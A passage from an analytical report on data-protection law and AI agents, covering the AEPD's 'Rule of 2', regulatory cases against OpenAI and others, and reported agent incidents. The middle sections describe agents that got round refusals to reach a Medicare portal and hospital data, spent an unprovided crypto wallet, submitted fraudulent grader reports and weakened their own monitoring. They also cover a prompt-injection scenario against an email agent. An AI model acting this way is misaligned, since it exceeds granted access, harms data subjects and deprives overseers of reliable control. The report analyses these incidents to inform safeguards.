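The AEPD warns against accumulating measures without evidence that they work, which it calls "security theatre". In the case of the boiler email, a fixed form would have prevented the disclosure, approval might have, and a step limit would not have. An impact assessment that only lists the three measures does not show these differences in effect.

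### The Rule of 2

The Rule of 2 applies the same approach to attacks from outside. Under this rule, an agent should not combine all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and unsupervised action. It began in 2021 as a security rule for web browsers, and others later adapted it to AI agents.

The AEPD gives the example of an agent that answers email automatically. Anyone can send it a message, and a message may contain hidden instructions. If the agent also has unrestricted access to sensitive files and can send replies by itself, a stranger might get it to send those files out, copy them elsewhere in the organisation or change its own long-term memory. The AEPD concludes that nobody should permit this configuration. The operator must remove at least one of the three elements.

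| What the operator removes | How the email agent then works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Action without supervision | It reads messages and files and drafts replies, and a person sends them | The person approves a reply that discloses too much |
| Untrusted input | It handles only messages whose source and content the operator can trust | The agent makes a mistake of its own, or an attacker takes over a trusted account |
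| Sensitive data | It answers anyone, using only public information such as opening hours | It gives wrong answers, or mishandles sensitive details in the message itself |

The rule works even when an operator cannot predict what a stranger will write or how the model will respond. To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs a way to feed it text, data worth stealing that the agent can access, and a way to send that data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. This is useful because nobody can list every wording that might mislead a language model.

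The AEPD presents the rule as a minimum for cybersecurity. An agent can satisfy it and still use outdated information or read far more than it needs. The rule also assumes that an agent has access only to what its operator gave it, but an incident in Australia shows that this assumption can be wrong.

### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI researchers had an internal model use the internet to research public spending on medicines. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the agent was repeatedly blocked, looked for other ways to get the information, and gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It obtained public and non-public files and wrote files to the server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports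 that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

The agent does not seem to have reached anyone's personal data. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, as saying that the files contained aggregated statistics and the impact was "relatively minor". The government set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Prime Minister of Australia did not name the privacy regulator among the taskforce's members, and the regulator does not appear to have announced its own inquiry. That is unsurprising if only statistics were involved.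 The incident is still useful evidence about agents, because the files could have been patients' records.

The task, research on public spending, was harmless, and an assessment that judged risk by purpose would have ranked it near the bottom. The agent also seems to have satisfied the Rule of 2 at the outset, since it read untrusted web pages and acted unsupervised but had no sensitive data. It then reached files that nobody had given it. The rule requires such an agent to be unable to reach sensitive data, so giving it none is not enough. In this case the barrier was on Services Australia's server, where OpenAI could not inspect or repair it.

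A list of approved destinations would have been a better limit. The AEPD notes that an agent answering questions about regulations does not need web access if it has an up-to-date collection of the texts, and a collection of published health statistics might have been enough here. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI has since adopted a broader limit, blocking its models from the live internet during training and evaluation.

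OpenAI could reconstruct the incident from its records, but only slowly. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, up to 55 days after it happened, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as Information Age reports. OpenAI emailed a public mailbox at Services Australia 29 days later, and staff there noticed the message the next day. If the files had contained personal data and the GDPR had applied, the agency's 72 hours for reporting the breach would have started only when it learned of the breach. It could have met that deadline even though the people affected had already waited 12 weeks.

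White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of the Australian parliament in October and described new internal measures.

### How often agents exceed their limits

In September 2026 OpenAI began to publish reports of such incidents systematically. It released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports from the previous six months. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, describes unreleased models that hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online. By mid-October OpenAI had reported 19 incidents, most of them from May or June.

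Two of the later cases concern access limits. In one, a model that OpenAI called "highly persistent" downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. In the other, a model being tested found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the money to complete its task. Forlini reports that both models questioned in their written reasoning whether to go ahead, and that the second decided the funds were "effectively abandoned".

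An operator could have software pause an agent whenever its written reasoning contains such doubts about permission. That might have stopped both models before they acted. But a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what determines its behaviour, so an agent that expresses no doubts may still be exceeding its limits.

Operators also cannot leave supervision to other models alone. An automated grader marked some of the hospital-data model's responses as correct, and on 6 October another grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. OpenAI has also reported that some agents weakened the monitoring of their own work.

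These reports describe cases and do not give a rate. Even if all 19 cases had come from the review of billions of runs, the resulting rate of less than one in 50 million would be badly misleading. Many runs probably never met a barrier, and OpenAI decides which cases fit its framework. There may also be cases it has not found, since it learned of three of the four cases it added in October only months after they happened.

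A customer would learn more from knowing how often an agent that meets a refusal tries to get round it. Suppose the boiler agent meets a refusal in 2 per cent of 2,600 repairs a year, and tries to get round one refusal in 20. The association should then expect two or three attempts a year, which its barriers must withstand. If the developer does not provide such a figure, the association should assume that attempts will happen.

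The published cases may overstate the danger from ordinary products, because most occurred during training and testing, and the agent in the Medicare case lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Training can also encourage the behaviour. Forlini cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argues that a model is more likely to cheat again if a scoring program failed to detect its cheating and rewarded it. He was discussing an incident in July, when OpenAI models under test got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026) reports that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, responded by urging care with agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses difficult tasks "without a safe exit" as part of the explanation.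 That suggests the association could take the inexpensive precaution of letting its agent report that it could not get an early appointment and pass the task to staff.

### An attack with someone else's agent

*Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first such breach notified in Spain was an attack on an organisation by a third party using an agent. The organisation had not lost control of an agent of its own. The attacker's agent logged in, searched the application for flaws and found one that let it modify personal data and access invoices. The Spanish authority announced the notification on 14 September. It had not yet analysed the details, which came from the organisation, and cautioned that one notification does not show a trend.

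The legal question for the organisation is whether its security was appropriate to the risk, the same question Bulgaria's revenue agency faced after its intrusion. Attackers' use of AI agents may change the answer. Constantin reports that the authority wants risk analyses to cover AI-supported attacks explicitly, and warns that response procedures designed for manual attacks may be too slow when an agent tests several systems at once. The housing association would have to consider this even if it didn't use an AI agent to book repairs.

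### Whether greater capability makes limits less reliable

A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes, probably including errors like the boiler email. It is more likely to understand that a contractor does not need a medical detail, and less likely to misread a file early in a long task. Written instructions should therefore work better as models improve, but they are never a guarantee.

Greater capability is less helpful when a limit stands between the agent and its goal. The Medicare agent's problem was not a lack of capability, since a less capable model would have met the same refusals and probably given up. Customers also want persistence, because an agent that stops at the first obstacle is of little use.

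Suppose that a barrier has a flaw which an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding on each attempt, and that the agent makes 1,000 independent attempts overnight. The chance that it gets through is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent. If a better model's attempts are ten times as likely to succeed, its chance of getting through the same barrier is about 63 per cent. An operator can use a capable model to look for flaws first, and set circuit breakers to stop the agent after a few refusals instead of 1,000.

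Keeping data off every system the agent can reach is more robust than putting barriers around it, because an agent that can get round barriers still cannot read a file that isn't there. But a capable agent can infer some of what it cannot read. An agent that sees only repair histories may notice requests for a handrail and a walk-in shower and conclude that the tenant has difficulty walking. A better model will draw more such conclusions from the same records. As models improve, restricting what the agent can read therefore protects sensitive data less completely, and restricting what it can send, and to whom, becomes more important.

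The most dependable limits also remove much of the reason for using an agent. If an agent only reads three details, fills in a form and contacts one contractor, an ordinary program could do most of the work. For boiler repairs, the association loses almost nothing by accepting these limits. If it wants an agent to answer tenants' letters, a form will not be enough, and it will have to rely partly on software barriers and staff approval, either of which can fail.

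## What enforcement has changed

Access limits and approval steps cost money and make an agent less useful, so some companies will adopt them only if an authority insists. Data protection authorities have acted against several AI developers since 2022. They have mostly objected to decisions such as collecting data without a clear legal ground, telling people too little about it or letting children sign up, and seldom to anything a model later said or an agent later did. Italy's case against OpenAI is the fullest example. It ended in March 2026, when a court annulled OpenAI's fine without deciding whether the company had broken the law.

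### Italy's order against ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) reports that the bug also exposed paying subscribers' names, email addresses, billing details and partial card details, and that OpenAI notified 440 people in Italy. Ten days after the breach, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing data about people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there.

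The bug was in an open-source library and OpenAI fixed it the same day, so the breach had nothing to do with how a language model chooses its words. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* nevertheless attributes the ban to ChatGPT's outputs. The conditions that the Garante set on 11 April for lifting the ban suggest other priorities. OpenAI had to:

- explain to users and non-users how it used their data in training, and show users this explanation before they registered;
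- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal ground for training;
- let people object to the use of their data and have data corrected or erased;
- ask users in Italy for their age and submit a plan for checking it;
- run an information campaign in the Italian media.

OpenAI reported at the end of April that it had complied, and ChatGPT returned to Italy after about four weeks. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban with a new privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age checks, all without a fine. OpenAI might have made some of these changes anyway, but it is unlikely to have made them within a month.

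Only the condition on correction and erasure concerned what ChatGPT said about people, and it seems to have had the least effect. When noyb filed its first complaint a year later, OpenAI still said it could not correct a false date of birth.

### The fine of 2024

The Garante continued its investigation, opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November. The fine was 1.58 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover for 2023. The Garante also ordered a six-month information campaign on radio, television and the internet and in newspapers, the first time it had used this power.

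As Chiara explains, the fine rested on five findings:

- **The breach.** OpenAI had told the Irish authority about it and assumed that Ireland would inform the others. But OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, so it should have notified every authority whose residents the breach affected.
- **The legal ground for training.** OpenAI said that it relied on its legitimate interests. The assessments it produced did not prove that it had settled on this ground by the day of the launch.
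- **Information.** The privacy policy was in English only, users could not easily read it before signing up, and it did not mention training. OpenAI pointed to its research papers, but the Garante saw no reason why the public would have read them.
- **Children.** OpenAI had no age checks, although its terms allowed users from the age of 13 with their parents' consent.
- **The first information campaign.** OpenAI had run it in 2023 without agreeing the content with the Garante.

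A company could have met all five duties even if its model's answers were random. OpenAI did argue that the number of users had been unforeseeable. It had released ChatGPT in English as a "research preview", without targeting Italy, and told the Garante that it had not expected so many people to sign up. The Garante still fined OpenAI, but treated its later corrections as a mitigating factor.

The Garante also examined a sixth issue, the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers, where unpredictability did matter. OpenAI had tried to remove inaccurate material during training, taught its models to refuse requests for sensitive information about people, and let users report errors. The Garante acknowledged these measures but still classified the inaccuracy as a continuing infringement. This classification supports the strict view, but it is only one authority's provisional opinion, because the Garante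 decided that the Irish authority was now responsible for continuing infringements and sent it the file. The Garante also referred the question of whether OpenAI could lawfully rely on legitimate interests. The fine therefore covered neither accuracy nor legitimate interests, the two issues that matter most to other developers of language models.

### Why the Court of Rome annulled the fine

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) accepted the first, that the Garante was no longer the competent authority, and annulled the whole decision.

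When a company's processing affects people in several EU countries, Article 56 of the GDPR gives the lead to the authority of the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment. OpenAI founded its Irish company on 24 March 2023, four days after the breach. The Irish authority recognised that company as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened proceedings and more than eight months before the Garante imposed the fine.

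The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended before February 2024, and that it had correctly sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless another authority has already taken a final decision. The EDPB wrote that the issue arises "mainly" with continuing infringements, which the court took to mean that it can also arise with completed ones. The court added that a judge should not have to examine the merits of a case to decide which authority may handle it. Other authorities that had opened cases against OpenAI had already passed their files to Ireland.

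The court did not consider the other nine grounds, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training, informed people properly or needed age checks. The annulment therefore does not clear OpenAI or weaken the Garante's reasoning on those points.

It is unclear whether the Garante will get another hearing. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reported in June that an appeal to Italy's supreme court was still possible. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) lists no appeal after the annulment.

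### The lead authority problem

Lawyers disagree about what happens to the case now. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects the Irish authority to take it over. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that it can. They argue that a lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment, and that OpenAI's conduct at the launch came before it was established in Ireland. Their best example is the unreported breach, because OpenAI's 72 hours for reporting it ran out on 23 March 2023, the day before it founded the Irish company. If Ireland has no power over the failure to report and Italy has lost its power, nobody can penalise it.

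The judgment fits the law firm's reading better. The court held that the Garante should have transferred the proceedings, and a transfer would be pointless if the Irish authority could not act on them. But the court did not examine Ireland's powers, and a single judge at first instance cannot settle a point of EU law. Christakis and Monga reasonably suggest that the CJEU should decide it.

The ruling gives foreign developers that face investigations in several countries an incentive to open an office in one of them. If that country's authority recognises the establishment in time, the company can have every unfinished case moved there. The drawback for the company is that it then has staff and assets in the EU that an authority can reach.

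DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has not taken that step. In January 2025 the Garante restricted its use of data about people in Italy, and the ban was still in force in March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum describes the ban as a response to DeepSeek's failure to engage with the GDPR's requirements. The unpredictability of its chatbot was not the issue. The ban largely shut DeepSeek out of the Italian market, but there is no sign that it changed how the company trains its models. According to Christakis and Monga, about a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek without a lead authority. If it opened an EU office now, only one of them would keep the case under the Rome court's reasoning.

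Some EU rules let a national regulator act without going through a lead authority. In November 2026 the Garante fined Meta €805 million over a Facebook feature that suggests photos and videos from the user's phone for posting. imgpress' *Facebook* (2026) reports that the feature was on by default for about 20 million Android users in Italy, and that a single vague permission covered it and other functions. Meta argued that Ireland should handle the case. The Garante replied that it was applying the EU's ePrivacy rules, which protect information stored on people's devices and do not provide for a lead authority. The case did not concern AI training, and Meta denies using the photos for it.

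The decision could still matter for agents that run on a phone or a laptop. Under the ePrivacy rules, a company generally needs consent before it reads information on someone's device, even if the data never leave the device and nobody is harmed. The rules exempt access that is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested, so a company might argue that its agent needed the files for the user's task. But the company could not defend itself by saying it had not foreseen what the agent would do with the files, because the access itself would be the infringement.

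### Whether OpenAI's fine was the only one

Cross-Border Data Forum calls the OpenAI decision the only final decision on the period when generative AI was launched to the public, and PPC Land calls it the only GDPR fine on "a generative AI launch". This seems correct about the launch of ChatGPT but is wrong about generative AI in general.

In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka, the US company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Replika chatbot provider Luka EUR 5 million* reports that Luka had not properly identified its legal grounds for processing, including for developing its model, and that the authority also objected to the privacy policy and age checks. The EDPB's summary adds that the Garante ordered Luka to comply, and the authority's press release announced a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model. Luka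 has challenged the decision in court, and the case is pending, according to a notice on the Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). The Garante first issued an order against Replika on 2 February 2023, eight weeks before it banned ChatGPT, so even the claim about the launch period should be read narrowly.

Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* reports that the Garante also fined the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI €158,000 for its handling of personal data.

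The Garante imposed all three fines. Its case against Replika, like its case against OpenAI, rested on matters that the company could have settled before anyone used its chatbot, although much of the risk of a companion chatbot lies in what it says to lonely or young users, which is difficult to foresee.

### Decisions said to reject autonomy as an excuse

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites several other decisions as evidence that authorities hold controllers responsible for what an AI system does by itself, but most of these decisions support the claim only weakly.

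The closest case is that of the Dutch tax authority, which used an automated scoring system to look for fraud in benefit claims. The system marked thousands of people from minorities as suspects, and many had to repay large sums and suffered lasting harm. According to the paper, the tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the cause was a poorly understood model, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected this. If so, this is the only case in this group where an operator blamed a system it did not understand, and the strict view prevailed. However, the paper's sources for this exchange are a parliamentary report and the data protection authority's advice on a later compensation bill, neither of which is an enforcement decision. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for storing and using applicants' nationalities.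 That objection concerned the system's inputs and would have applied however well anyone understood the model.

Clearview AI sells a search engine for faces, built from more than three billion images that its software collected from the web. According to the paper, French, British, Italian and Greek decisions against the company held that the collection was Clearview's responsibility and not an autonomous act of the algorithm. The principle is sound, but the case hardly tests it, because the software collected faces as Clearview had designed it to.

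In 2020 Hamburg's authority fined the clothing company H&M about €35 million because managers at a service centre had kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs, some of them from casual conversations. The paper also cites this fine as a case of AI-assisted profiling, but it appears to have had nothing to do with AI.

The UK case against Snap concerned AI but ended without a final order. In October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary notice because it thought Snap had not properly assessed the risks of its chatbot, My AI, particularly to children. Snap produced a fuller assessment, and the ICO closed the inquiry in May 2024. The case shows that an authority can make a company assess its chatbot's risks more thoroughly. It does not establish that deploying a system without technical restrictions is a breach, although the paper suggests it does.

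### Fines announced and fines paid

The Clearview case also shows that fines may achieve little against a company with no presence in the EU. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. In 2023 the French authority added €5.2 million because the company had not shown that it was complying with the order to stop collecting French residents' data and to delete the data it already held. There is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of these fines. noyb, which filed a criminal complaint against the company in Austria in October 2025, says it ignores the European authorities.

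Authorities can usually make companies with large European offices pay fines eventually, but the companies can appeal. PPC Land cites an estimate that authorities have announced €7.1 billion in GDPR fines since 2018, of which courts have annulled or are still reviewing about €2.8 billion. It also quotes noyb's claim that Ireland has collected only 0.6 per cent of the fines it has imposed on large US technology companies. noyb is a harsh critic of the Irish authority, and the low figure partly reflects appeals that the companies may yet lose. Still, a fine that a company might pay years later puts less pressure on it than OpenAI faced during the four weeks when it could not offer ChatGPT in Italy.

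The fault rule makes large fines harder to defend. In the same month as the Rome ruling, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon over targeted advertising. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the court largely agreed that Amazon had infringed the GDPR but found that the data protection authority had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. Fault is much easier to prove when a company never wrote down its legal ground than when its model behaved in a way nobody foresaw.

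### What the Irish authority has achieved by negotiation

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for many of the largest AI developers. In this area, it has relied more on talks with companies before they launch a product than on fines. The Data Protection Commission (2026) reported in September that it had dealt with about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. The companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, X and DeepSeek. Most of these contacts ended in recommendations.

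Its full report, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), describes this supervision as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. The aim is to influence a product's design before any processing starts. This timing is useful for training data because they are much easier to leave out than to remove later.

The Commission says that it secured significant improvements in legal grounds, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children. This is its account of its own work, and outsiders cannot compare the products with what the companies would otherwise have released. The list does not include the accuracy of outputs, and the report's chapter of observations on AI has about seven pages on the legal basis and about one on automated decisions.

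Two of the Commission's interventions had publicly visible effects. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train models on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. When it resumed almost a year later, it had improved its notices and objection procedure, removed identifying details from some of the data and added output filters. Although the dispute was about training, the filters are one of the few changes in this area that affect a model's outputs.

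In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train xAI's chatbot Grok. X gave a permanent undertaking about this use of the posts, and the case ended in September. Cross-Border Data Forum calls it the first time a lead authority had used these urgent powers against AI. The dispute was about whether X could use the posts, so it did not matter what Grok might say after training on them.

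Grok's outputs later led to an investigation under a different law. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes how Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, investigated illegal AI-generated images on X. Ofcom could examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of users seeing such images, but it had no power to investigate how the standalone Grok service created them.

The latest intervention stopped companies from training models on private messages read by agents. In the *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), the Commission points out that such an agent also sees what other people have written to its user, and that these people are unlikely to know the agent exists. The companies gave up their plans after what the Commission calls "extensive engagement". Several also committed not to train on special category data such as health information.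 Talks on such data and other issues continue.

The value of these commitments depends on how well the Commission can check them. The Commission does not name the companies or explain how it will verify what goes into their training data, though it threatens further action where necessary. Its statement also covers only training. If one of these companies had supplied the housing association's boiler agent, the promise would have kept the tenant's old complaint out of the next model, but the email to the contractor would still have mentioned the surgery.

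### Data going in and behaviour coming out

The table compares the main cases. "Unpredictability" means that the system's unforeseen behaviour was part of the dispute.

| Case | Main objection | Role of unpredictability | What changed | Whether the result stood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ban of 2023 | Information, legal ground, children | Minor | Privacy notice, opt-out, age checks | The Garante lifted it on conditions |
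| OpenAI, fine of 2024 | The same, and the unreported breach | Only on accuracy, which went to Ireland | Little beyond the earlier changes | Annulled, merits undecided |
| Replika | Legal ground, privacy policy, age checks | None apparent | The Garante ordered compliance | Challenge pending |
| DeepSeek | Failure to engage with the GDPR | None | Largely excluded from the Italian market | In force in March 2026 |
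| Clearview AI | Collecting faces without a legal ground | None | No sign of change in Europe | Fines apparently unpaid |
| Dutch tax authority | Use of nationality data | Reportedly pleaded and rejected | Parliamentary inquiry and compensation for victims | No annulment known |
| Meta, training on public posts | Legal ground, information, right to object | Minor | Better notices and objections, output filters | Training resumed in May 2025 |
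| X, training of Grok | Use of public posts | None | X gave up the processing | Undertaking accepted by the court |
| Agents and private messages | Planned training on private messages | None | Companies dropped the plan | Commitments, not yet tested |

Duties about the data that goes into AI systems have changed conduct far more than duties about how the systems behave. One reason is that authorities can check compliance with the data duties without predicting a system's behaviour. They can see whether a privacy notice mentions training and whether a company had a written legal ground on the day of the launch. But to prove that a chatbot makes too many false statements about people, an authority would need a large test and a standard that the GDPR does not supply.

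A second reason is that a company can immediately obey an order about inputs. X could stop using the posts, but OpenAI could not immediately stop ChatGPT from inventing dates of birth. Models have since become more accurate, mainly because developers improved training and added web search. None of the decisions above appears to have caused these improvements.

The Dutch fine on Uber is a partial exception, but even there the authority objected to the lack of human review and did not need to show that any particular suspension was wrong.

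This pattern may partly reflect the age of the cases, most of which concern the years from 2020 to 2024, when model training was new to the authorities and agents hardly existed. The accuracy complaints against OpenAI could still lead to a decision on outputs, and the first serious disclosure by an agent could lead to a decision on actions. Until then, developers know fairly well what an authority will ask about their training data but can only guess whether it will tolerate a model that gives one false answer in ten thousand.

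Duties on inputs indirectly limit some unforeseen behaviour, since a model cannot repeat a private message that was never in its training data, but they do not stop it from inventing an accusation.
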